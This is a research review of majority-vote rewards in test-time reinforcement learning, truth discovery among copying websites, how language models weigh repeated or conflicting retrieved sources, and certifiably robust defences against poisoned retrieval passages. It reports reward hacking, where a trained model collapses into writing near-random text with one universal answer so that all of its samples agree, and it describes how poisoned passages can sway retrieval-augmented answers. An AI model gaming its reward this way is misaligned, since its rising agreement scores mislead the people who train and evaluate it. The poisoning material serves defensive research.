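Majority-vote and reference-answer rewards match at each step but produce different models. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same questions with each reward and tested both versions on MATH-500. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers had risen 24 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26 with reference answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with reference answers. Doubling the batch from 256 to 512 questions did not close an earlier gap, so the loss of direction within each batch cannot fully explain the difference.

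Small errors may build up over many steps. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the correct gradients. The errors were nearly independent but accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

The comparison also leaves out the hardest questions. If every sample is wrong, scoring against reference answers gives them all a reward of 0, so the question does not affect the update. Majority voting still rewards the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues excluded these questions and those on which every sample was right, which removed 92 of the 256 questions in the first Qwen3-4B batch. Putting them back hardly changed the estimate for very large batches, but in the actual batch it raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75. On a benchmark that a model almost never gets right, nearly all of the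 update would come from questions on which every sample is wrong.

### Improvement followed by collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on others. For two of the training sets, majority-vote rewards worked about as well as reference answers. On the hardest set, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy with majority-vote rewards at first rose as fast as with reference answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with reference answers continued to improve the model.

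During the decline, the majority-vote reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the highest possible reward because all the samples agree. Shafayat and colleagues call it reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task. They saw a similar collapse on one of the easier sets when they trained on it for more than two passes.

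Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collapse on a much smaller set. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Hardly any pseudo-labels were correct at any point, yet the average agreement rate rose steadily to nearly 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy had started at only 0.8%, so the more striking result is the rise in agreement, which on its own would have looked like steady progress.

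Average accuracy can also hide damage on individual problems. Lin and colleagues tracked each problem through training with three models and two benchmarks. Only 0.7% of the problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6% were solvable at first but the models then got worse at them. The 31-to-1 ratio between these figures exaggerates the harm, because any substantial drop may count as damage, but a problem counts as learned only if the model could not solve it before. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at 54% of the problems in MATH-500, but its average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

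Wilson's results on individual problems are much more favourable. Among 134 difficult MATH-500 problems that the model did not train on, 13 of the 66 wrong majority answers became correct after 20 steps, and only 3 of the 68 correct ones became wrong.

### Why some runs improve and others collapse

These studies differ in several ways at once, so none of them isolates a single cause:

| Study and model | Training questions | Questions per step | Result |
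|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 29,000 | 256 | Accuracy rose over 20 steps |
| Shafayat and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | 16 | Accuracy rose, then collapsed after 400 to 600 steps |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30, repeated up to 240 times | 24 | Agreement neared 100% and accuracy fell to zero |

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that false majorities are much more common on harder benchmarks. Zuo and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. They also trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 many times over and saw large gains, so repetition alone does not cause a collapse. Their 7-billion-parameter model started at 12.9%, while the model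 that collapsed on AIME 2025 started at 0.8%.

**Batch size.** Wilson and colleagues estimate that a batch needs about 37 to 66 questions, depending on the model, before the correct gradients' shared direction outweighs the differences between individual questions. Both collapses in the table happened with smaller batches. This fits the theory, but a controlled test would have to change only the batch size.

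Wilson and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show a collapse. The longest lasted 26 steps and covered 6,656 questions, about as many as Shafayat's model had seen after 416 steps, when it was near its peak. Wilson and colleagues also report that the model's output became sharply more random after step 15, but they did not study that phase.

**The model's earlier training.** In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models wrong reference answers for some training questions. The Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics and science in pre-training, still improved in those subjects. A Llama model on mathematics and a Qwen model on unfamiliar graph puzzles did worse once half of the answers were wrong. The Llama model's training reward rose almost equally fast however many answers were wrong, which suggests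 that it was memorizing them. Further pre-training on mathematics, followed by practice on worked reasoning, made a Llama model much more robust to wrong answers, so the difference in robustness comes largely from training and not from the model family.

The following account fits most of this evidence. At first, the model's false majorities on mathematics problems come from many different mistakes, so their gradients mostly cancel, while gradients from correct majorities reinforce habits that help on many problems, such as careful working. As training continues, further gains get harder to find, and a shortcut such as giving the same answer to every question becomes the easiest way to raise the reward. Because this shortcut works on every question, its gradients point in similar directions. The last step is an inference, since nobody has yet measured gradients during a collapse.

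A popular misconception could cause trouble much earlier if it produces wrong answers to many questions. Wilson and colleagues expect their method to fail in such cases, but they tested it only on mathematics.

### Remedies and the information they add

**Abstaining on weak majorities** adds no outside information. Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the DAPO problems where the original model's answers agreed most. Training did not collapse in three passes over these problems, and it reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with reference answers. This method works if weak majorities are wrong more often than strong ones, but it keeps every wrong answer that has a strong majority.

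Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when the majority is weak, among other changes to the method. Their version matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 tests, but in two of those 24, both on AIME 2025, every method collapsed. They acknowledge that their version does not correct a consistent false majority.

Lin and colleagues instead track how often the winning answer changes. They give less weight to unstable votes and often skip questions on which a strong majority has formed after a period of competition. Their full method also gives a small reward to common minority answers. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.5% accuracy across four benchmarks, compared with 42.3% with ordinary majority-vote training. The method would largely fail to catch questions on which the model always gives the same wrong answer, because no other answer competes with it.

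The Co-Reward training method rewards a model when its answers to different phrasings of a question agree. This should help when a mistake depends on the wording, but rephrasing adds no new facts, so a misconception that persists across phrasings would still be rewarded. In Wang's tests, Co-Reward was less accurate than ordinary majority-vote training in 23 of 30 cases and more accurate in only two. One of those two was a Llama model that collapsed with majority-vote training and reached 35.8% with Co-Reward, still below its original 43.5%.

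**Tool checks** use calculations to weight the votes. In the method of Liao and colleagues, a second model turns each solution into a short program and runs it. If the output matches the solution's answer, that solution typically gets five votes instead of one. Suppose that 26 samples give 18 and 22 give the correct answer, 12, and that 4 of the first group and 11 of the second pass the check. The wrong answer then gets $22 + 4 \times 5 = 42$ votes and the correct one gets $11 + 11 \times 5 = 66$, so the pseudo-label changes from 18 to 12.

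Tool checks improved on ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 of Liao's comparisons, though often only slightly. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. About half of the AIME gain remained when the second model evaluated the solutions without running any code. The checks were only about 73% accurate, and giving them extra votes worked better than relying on them completely. If a solution misinterprets the question, a program can also repeat that error and confirm the wrong answer.

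The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered a model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic program as the checker raised it to 78.5%. The program can test directly whether a solution fits every statement in the puzzle, which is a kind of check that few questions about history or medicine allow.

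A small set of reference answers can be used to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat's DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so reference answers for 1% of the problems (about 174) were enough to stop close to the peak.

Shafayat and colleagues also prevented the collapse without any reference answers, by taking all the pseudo-labels from the original model and keeping them fixed. The model then cannot increase its reward by drifting towards one universal answer. However, at step 20 of Wilson's run, labels from the original model delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh labels. Fixed labels also preserve every false majority that the original model had.

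## Agreement and copying among websites

When someone checks a fact by opening several web pages, the votes come from documents instead of models, and shared errors often come from copying. *Truth discovery* is the study of how to choose the most probable value when many sources conflict. Most of its methods have no reference answers to learn from. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, these methods assume that a source is reliable if it often gives true values, and that a value is probably true if reliable sources give it.

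### Stock prices and flight times

In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2012), Li, Dong and colleagues measured how well voting works on data that people expect to be accurate. In July 2011 they collected figures on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites, and in December 2011 they collected the times and gates of 1,200 flights from 38 websites.

The reference answers for 100 of the flights came from the three airlines' own websites. Those for 200 of the stocks came from a vote among five popular financial sites, including NASDAQ and Yahoo! Finance. The stock reference answers are therefore majority answers, and an error shared by most of the five sites would count as correct. This makes the flight results better evidence.

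The table shows the results for one day of each collection:

| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Different values per item, on average | 3.7 | 1.45 |
| Precision of voting | 0.908 | 0.864 |
| Precision without the copies | 0.923 | 0.927 |
| Errors removed by dropping the copies | 16% | 46% |

Precision here is the share of items on which the most common value was right. The flight sites disagreed much less than the stock sites, but their most common value was right less often. Many conflicts over stocks came from different definitions, such as whether a dividend was quarterly or annual. Wrong flight data had spread from site to site.

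When more than half of the stock sites gave the same value, that value was right 98% of the time, compared with 88% for flights. On the 11% of flight items where between 50% and 60% of the sites gave the leading value, it was right only half the time.

Li, Dong and colleagues identified the copies mostly from visible signs, such as a partner's logo or another site's search form, and kept one site from each group of copying sites. Eleven stock sites took their data from one company, whose figures were 92% accurate, so these copies did little harm. Sixteen flight sites belonged to five groups, and the two largest groups were only 71% and 53% accurate.

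### Five websites, two of them copies

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the problem with five sites that list the employers of five database researchers. Site 1 gives the correct employer for all five. Sites 4 and 5 copied site 3, and site 5 introduced an error of its own.

| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Vote of sites 1–3 | Vote of all five |
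|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft | MIT | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin (wrong) |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA | Tie | BEA (wrong) |
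| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington | Google | Washington (wrong) |

Without the two copying sites, majority voting gives the correct answer for four researchers and a tie for Carey. Including those sites makes the majority answer wrong for Carey and for two of those four, DeWitt and Halevy.

### Weighting sites by accuracy

One remedy is to give more weight to accurate sites. Suppose that a site gives the true value with probability $A$, and otherwise picks one of $n$ false values at random. It then gives a particular value with probability $A$ if that value is true, and with probability $(1-A)/n$ if some other value is true. Its support therefore multiplies the odds of that value, compared with any other, by

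$$\frac{A}{(1-A)/n} = \frac{nA}{1-A}$$

If the sites are independent, we can multiply these factors, or equivalently add their logarithms, so each site adds $\log\frac{nA}{1-A}$ to the score of the value it supports. Ai and colleagues proved that this same weight, with $n = K-1$, is best for votes among models.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, apply this to Carey's employer. They assume that $n = 5$ and that the first three sites have accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4. To get a value's probability, we divide its factor by the sum of the factors for all six possible values:

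| Value | Supported by | Factor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Irvine | Site 1 | 161.7 | 92.1% |
| AT&T | Site 2 | 7.5 | 4.3% |
| BEA | Site 3 | 3.3 | 1.9% |
| Each of three other values | No site | 1 | 0.6% |

The weights break the tie in favour of the correct answer, and would do so even if we wrongly counted the copies as independent. With accuracies of 0.4 for site 4 and 0.2 for site 5, BEA's factor would rise to 13.9, and UC Irvine would still have a probability of 87%. But this calculation uses the sites' real accuracies, which are normally unknown.

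### How the weights can confirm a false majority

Truth discovery methods usually estimate the accuracies in a loop:

1. Give every site the same weight and take a vote.
2. Estimate each site's accuracy from how often its values win.
3. Take a new vote, using weights based on these accuracies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

This is circular, because the method estimates accuracy from agreement and then weights agreement by accuracy, but it can still work. With only sites 1 to 3, the first vote settles the affiliations of four of the five researchers. Site 1 agrees with the vote on all four, site 2 on three and site 3 on two, so site 1 gets the most weight and the second vote correctly places Carey at UC Irvine.

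With all five sites, the loop goes wrong because the copies have already decided the first vote:

| | Really right | Agrees with the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Site 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Site 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Site 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Site 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The best site now looks worse than all three sites in the copying group. Suppose we count perfect agreement as 90% accuracy, to avoid infinite weights, and again use $n = 5$. The three sites that support BEA multiply its odds by $45 \times 45 \times 20 = 40{,}500$, while UC Irvine gets a factor of only 3.3. This puts BEA's probability above 99.9%. The second vote gives the same five answers as the first, so the loop stops, and three false answers look almost certain.

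The loop tends to settle on a false consensus when sites that share errors win enough of the first votes to look more accurate than the others. If they win only a few, their other mistakes lower their weights, and later rounds can overturn the false majorities. For this reason, Li, Gao and colleagues recommend basing the starting weights on a few known answers or a trusted source.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

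Another remedy is to find the copies and discount them. Shared false values are much stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. Accurate sites often agree without copying because each item has only one true value, but independent sites rarely make the same mistake if many different mistakes are possible.

In one of their tests, Dong and colleagues assumed that independent sites are wrong 20% of the time, that each item has 100 equally likely false values, and that a copying site copies 80% of its values. Under these assumptions, the probabilities for one item are:

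| Two sites give | If independent | If one copies the other | Odds of copying multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Different values | 36% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

One shared false value is therefore as strong evidence of copying as about 33 shared true ones. The factor of 400 applies when errors are scattered. If everyone who is wrong about an item repeats the same misconception, two independent sites share it 4% of the time, and the factor falls to about 4. Dong and colleagues also describe versions of the method that allow for popular false values.

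The method then reduces the votes of probable copies. It considers the sites that support a value one at a time, and multiplies each site's vote by

$$\prod_{j} (1 - c\,P_j)$$

where $c$ is the share of values that a copying site copies, and $P_j$ is the probability of copying between this site and an earlier site $j$. With $c = 0.8$ and $P_j = 0.99$, three sites that copy one another have $1 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 1.25$ votes in total.

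This is circular too, because detecting copying requires knowing which values are false. Dong and colleagues therefore look for copying before the first vote, allowing for each shared value to be either true or false. In the five-site example, sites 1 and 2 initially look like probable copies because they share three values. Google beats Washington as Halevy's employer by only 1.30 votes to 1.25, but that is enough for the second round to treat Washington as a shared mistake. This makes the copying by sites 4 and 5 easier to distinguish from the independent agreement of sites 1 and 2. When the method also weights sites by accuracy, it gets all five researchers' employers right by the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, very close to the real ones.

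Dong and colleagues also tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed computer science books and their authors. They checked the results for 100 books against the book covers. Plain voting was right on 71%, accuracy weighting on 79%, copy detection on 83%, and the last two combined on 87%. A vote among the ten bookshops that others seemed to copy most was right on only 58%, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

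Deliberate deception is harder to detect. In simulations with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifying sites could not get one false value accepted if they copied all their other data from a single site. Six were enough when they filled in half of their other data at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough if the site they copied was otherwise perfectly accurate, though falsifying five values at once took more than 700. Coordinated propaganda sites could use similar tactics.

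### Wrong estimates can be worse than none

Li, Dong and colleagues compared plain voting with 15 truth discovery methods on the stock and flight data. They ran each method twice, first with accuracies that it estimated itself and then with accuracies measured against the reference answers. In the second run, they also told the copy-detecting method which sites were known copies. The table shows the precision of four of the methods:

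| Method | Stocks, estimated | Stocks, measured | Flights, estimated | Flights, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain voting | 0.908 | – | 0.864 | – |
| Accuracy weighting (AccuPr) | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.868 | 0.910 |
| Accuracy and item difficulty (3-Estimates) | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.708 | 0.870 |
| Accuracy and copy detection (AccuCopy) | 0.892 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.960 |

With measured accuracies, all 15 methods did better than plain voting on both collections. With estimated accuracies, 11 of the 15 did worse than plain voting on flights, because groups of inaccurate copies won votes and so looked reliable. The results with measured accuracies are somewhat inflated, since the same reference answers were used to set the weights and score the output, but this does not affect the losses with estimated accuracies.

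Wrong estimates of copying also lowered precision. AccuCopy was the best method on flights but did worse than plain voting on stocks, where its precision averaged 0.884 over the whole month, compared with 0.922 for voting. It treated figures very close to the truth as false, so independent sites with nearly correct figures appeared to share mistakes, and it discounted them as copies.

*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) found the same weaknesses when the sources were 13 AI agents built on five language models. Six of the agents used the weakest model. Plain voting correctly answered 62% of 160 general knowledge questions, while Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates accuracy from agreement, correctly answered 50%. Dawid–Skene's answers matched the most common answer among those six agents on 98.8% of the questions. In a simulation with independent agents,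 Dawid–Skene did better than voting, so the agents' shared errors caused its failure.

Berti-Equille then added a group of artificial agents that always gave the same wrong answer to science questions. Detecting copies by their shared errors failed, with an accuracy of about 46%. When a group's wrong answer wins the vote, the method counts it as true, so the group no longer seems to share any errors. Grouping agents by the model they were built on kept accuracy at about 86%, because an agent's underlying model does not depend on the vote.

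Even knowing who depends on whom does not always help. When the largest group was also the most accurate, counting it as roughly one vote usually lowered accuracy on the general knowledge questions. Berti-Equille tested two statistics based only on the answers, and neither reliably predicted when discounting would help. Testing the agents on twenty questions with known answers was more useful. On three of the four benchmarks, choosing the agent that did best on those questions was more accurate than every way of combining the agents.

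### Copied and machine-written text on the web

Copying is common in news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) found that 18.9% of about 200,000 sampled news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these copies come from wire services, shared ownership or syndication. A language model that searches the web may therefore find several versions of one report. *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles, keeps such duplicates, so its frequency counts reflect syndication, according to its documentation.

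The amount of copying varies between collections. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes a filter that removed 22.4% of the documents in an Armenian news collection as near-duplicates, but only 0.9% of those in a Russian collection from the same crawler. Discounting agreement among websites by a single amount to account for copying would therefore be too large a correction for some parts of the web and too small for others.

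These figures miss copies that use different words. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced how one news agency, STA, reused sentences from other agencies, and found that the reuse was rarely literal and often involved paraphrasing or summarizing. A shared false claim could still reveal such copying, but only if someone already knows that the claim is false.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, studied 5.1 million pages and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that 24% of the pages a web crawler can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The estimated share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected.

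The figure includes pages whose owners only used a model to edit their own text, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of pages are unreliable. But because models often share errors, two pages written by models can make the same false claim without either having copied the other. A search for duplicated text would miss this, and the pages would seem to be independent sources.

### From tables to free text

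Truth discovery is easiest on tables, where it is clear which values answer the same question. Li, Dong and colleagues still had to match 333 column names on the stock sites by hand, which left 153 distinct ones. Free text adds another source of error, because a program must first extract each claim and may do so incorrectly. Li, Gao and colleagues point out that it is then hard to tell whether the document or the extraction was wrong.

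One solution is to extract answers from the documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that writes questions such as "What causes COVID-19?", takes an answer from each source's documents, and then alternates as usual between voting on the answers and estimating each source's accuracy. The sources again start with equal weights, so a widely shared falsehood could still win the first vote and make the sites that repeat it look reliable.

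Text often omits true information without stating anything false. In *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) describe three sites that list the cast of a *Harry Potter* film. One site is complete, one names only Daniel Radcliffe, and one leaves out Rupert Grint and wrongly adds Johnny Depp. Grint and Depp each get one vote out of three, so no voting threshold can accept Grint and reject Depp. Zhao and colleagues solve this by estimating separately how often each site omits true values and how often it adds false ones. Similarly, a web page that does not mention a claim has not necessarily rejected it.

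Copy detection is also hard to scale because it compares every pair of sources. The 55 stock sites form 1,485 pairs, but a million websites would form about 500 billion. Most of those pairs would also have too little in common to compare. Of the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 listed at least ten of the same books, and the method flagged 508 of those pairs as probable copies. Two ordinary web pages may share only one or two claims, which is seldom enough to distinguish copying from independent agreement.

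Tracing where each claim came from may be more practical. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a language model to group sources by their "evidence root", the original interview, measurement or dataset that their support comes from. Two reporters who separately interviewed witnesses count as independent, while ten sites that rely on one press release count as a single root.

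*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulated combining 16 reports into one estimate with a stated range of uncertainty. When all 16 came from one root, a method that treated them as independent gave ranges that contained the true value only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that accounted for the common root. When each report had its own root, both methods reached 93%.

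## How models weigh retrieved documents that disagree

A chatbot that searches the web also has to settle conflicts among sources, but it seldom calculates a weight for each source as truth discovery methods do. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds the passages that best match the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. If the passages disagree, the version the user reads depends on ordinary next-token prediction. This basic process doesn't count how many passages support each version or check whether two passages come from the same source.

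### Which sources models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were about invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models could not know the answers from training. Each question came with two tables that differed in one fact. For example, one table gave Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987, and the model had to choose between them.

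The researchers first recorded the probability of each answer when neither table had a source. They then added invented sources, such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights" or a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505, and measured how much the probabilities changed. They showed each of the 7,440 pairs in both orders because many models tend to choose a table based on its position.

Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered",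 most models still usually picked one of the two facts, although they lacked the information to choose between them.

This order seems a sensible default, but the experiment cannot show that it leads to correct answers, because the facts were invented and have no correct answer.

### A second source or a second copy

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against social media support in three arrangements. The last column shows how far the models' answers moved, on average, compared with one government table against one social media table:

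| Support for the social media version | Users | Copies of the table | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user's table, shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |

Adding a second copy changed the answers by about 28 to 30 points, while adding a second user changed them by only about 4 to 6. Every model favoured the social media version over the government's whenever the prompt contained two copies, but with a single copy the models kept favouring the government's version, even when two users supported the social media one.

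The models responded strongly to a second copy of the same user's table, which adds no evidence, but weakly to a second user, who may have new evidence. Most of them even favoured an unsourced table shown twice over a sourced table shown once.

The researchers told the models to identify which sources supported each option, assess those sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition. The instruction weakened the effect of repetition but in most cases did not restore the original order of preference. The main exception was the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

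Training worked better in the one small model Schuster and colleagues tried, Gemma 3 4B. They trained it to give the same probabilities whether a table appeared once or twice, and also told it to consider credibility. Together, these cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency disagreed with a social media user. They acknowledge that deleting duplicates would also have worked in their experiment, but this is much harder on the web, where copies are often worded differently and copy detection makes mistakes.

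### Claims that contradict what a model knows

When facts are invented, models have no knowledge to weigh against the sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) instead used exam questions that the models had already answered correctly. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. To each question they added a claim that a tempting wrong option was correct, and they varied the source of the claim.

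Models adopted the false answer more often when it came from the user than from an unnamed third party, such as a friend, and far more often still when the prompt credited it to an expert, a reference work or several independent sources that agreed. The output of a lookup tool that the model itself had called was particularly influential. But most models followed the answer nearly as often when the user merely reported, in a single unverified sentence, that the tool had returned it.

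The researchers also told the models that a source had been correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models adopted its answer.

Another comparison included questions that the models had first got wrong, so half of the added claims were correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the claims when they came from the user and 27% when they came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively. Opus 5 therefore rejected at least 46% of the correct claims from credible sources, while Sonnet 5 accepted at least 96% of the false ones.

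### When following agreement is reasonable

Shapira and colleagues argue that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. Bayes' rule gives an ideal standard for this, but they do not assume that models follow it.

Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 90% of the probability to its own answer and 5% to option C. A source then says that C is correct. If the source is right with probability $A$ and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, its support multiplies the odds of C by $9A/(1-A)$, the same factor that truth discovery uses for websites:

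| Support for C | Factor | Probability of C | Probability of the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, right 20% of the time | 2.25 | 11% | 85% |
| One source, right 50% of the time | 9 | 32% | 64% |
| One source, right 90% of the time | 81 | 81% | 18% |
| Two independent sources, each right 50% of the time | 81 | 81% | 18% |
| The same two sources, if one copied the other | 9 | 32% | 64% |

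Two independent, moderately accurate sources justify changing an answer as much as one highly accurate source does. If one of the two copied the other, the model should keep its own answer. A prompt can simply tell the model that "several independent sources agree", but search results rarely show where each page got its information.

The table also assumes that mistakes are scattered across the wrong options. If a source that is right 90% of the time always chooses C when it is wrong, its factor falls from 81 to 9, and the model should again keep its own answer. This matters for the experiment because Shapira and colleagues chose the wrong option that another model rated most plausible, and real experts who made a mistake might well choose it too.

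Making a model defer less to users is a poor remedy. Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less likely to accept answers from reliable sources, and the two effects were closely correlated. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 parameters in Llama 3.1 8B that supported deference to users. On new questions with familiar wording, the model then deferred to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, and its general abilities hardly changed. But it also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources.

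### How people treat repeated reports

People can make a similar mistake. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave 240 people invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. For another group, all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side.

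Everyone then rated their confidence in the positive claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher the ratings were in the first two groups than in the third, along with the results of three later experiments:

| Experiment | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| News about Japan, after naming the sources | +14 | +11 |
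| News about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first three experiments, citing one source four times raised confidence almost as much as citing four different sources. Participants could usually identify the sources they had read, so poor memory does not explain the result.

In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with different sources were more believable than articles that shared one. Among these people, four different sources raised confidence by 20 points and a single repeated source by 14. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a real tendency to discount the repeated source.

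The bear experiment shows that people can discount repetition when the reason to do so is obvious. If only one student saw a bear, four articles that quote that student add almost nothing. With economic forecasts, readers might reasonably think that four writers chose the same expert because the expert was good. Yousif and colleagues consider this kind of explanation and do not rule it out. It cannot justify the models' responses in Schuster's experiment, where the same user's table appeared twice.

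### Answering from each document separately

Instead of showing a model all the documents at once, a system can isolate them. This is one of many defences against planted text. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes others that act during the search, when the results are ranked, or after an attack, to trace its source. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the basic method:

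1. Retrieve a fixed number of passages, such as ten.
2. Have the model answer from each passage alone, or say that it doesn't know.
3. Combine the answers by a fixed rule, such as choosing the most common one.

A corrupted passage can then change only its own answer. Suppose an attacker controls two of ten passages about the world's highest mountain. Of the other eight, five give Everest, two give K2 and one gives no answer. The attacker can raise K2 to four votes at most, so Everest still wins. In general, corrupted passages cannot change the result if the leading answer among the clean passages is ahead by more votes than there are corrupted passages.

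Full sentences are harder to count, so Xiang and colleagues also developed a version that counts keywords. Each answer can add only one vote to a keyword, and the model writes its final answer from the most frequent keywords without seeing the passages again. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, their defence was 71% accurate without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, they proved that no attack within the assumed limit would make the answer wrong.

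This guarantee requires useful passages to outnumber corrupted ones. Suppose five of the ten passages are irrelevant, two are accurate and three repeat a falsehood. The falsehood wins by three votes to two, although only 30% of the passages are corrupted.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the original text. It also begins with a separate answer from each document, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, and the model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the system uses the one with higher-ranked search results.

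One way to handle retrieved documents that disagree is to check them for contradictions and keep the largest set that is consistent. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupted and the contradiction check is accurate enough, the chance of selecting a corrupted document provably shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows. With a perfect check, the method selects exactly the clean documents as long as fewer than half are corrupted. But if six of ten documents give the same false answer, those six form the largest consistent set, and the method discards the four accurate ones.

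Shen and colleagues argue that search rank is useful outside information because attackers struggle to reach the top results. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on it because attackers can manipulate it. In the 2025 method, rank only breaks ties, so it could not rescue the four accurate documents.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms small groups of retrieved passages, represents each group as a list of numbers, and selects a group that lies close to more than half of the others. It does not generate a separate answer from each passage. The guarantee holds only if more than half of the groups are free of poisoned text. Eight passages in groups of three make 56 groups. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of them clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee covers at most one poisoned passage.

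They tested the small model Mistral-7B with 20% of the passages poisoned. The table shows its accuracy, with the share of questions on which the attack succeeded in brackets:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 26% (46%) | 17% (48%) |
| Keyword counting | 66% (9%) | 56% (24%) |
| PRA-RAG | 62% (1%) | 37% (3%) |

The newer method blocked more attacks but was much less accurate on HotpotQA. It took about 6 seconds per question on both benchmarks, compared with about 26 for keyword counting.

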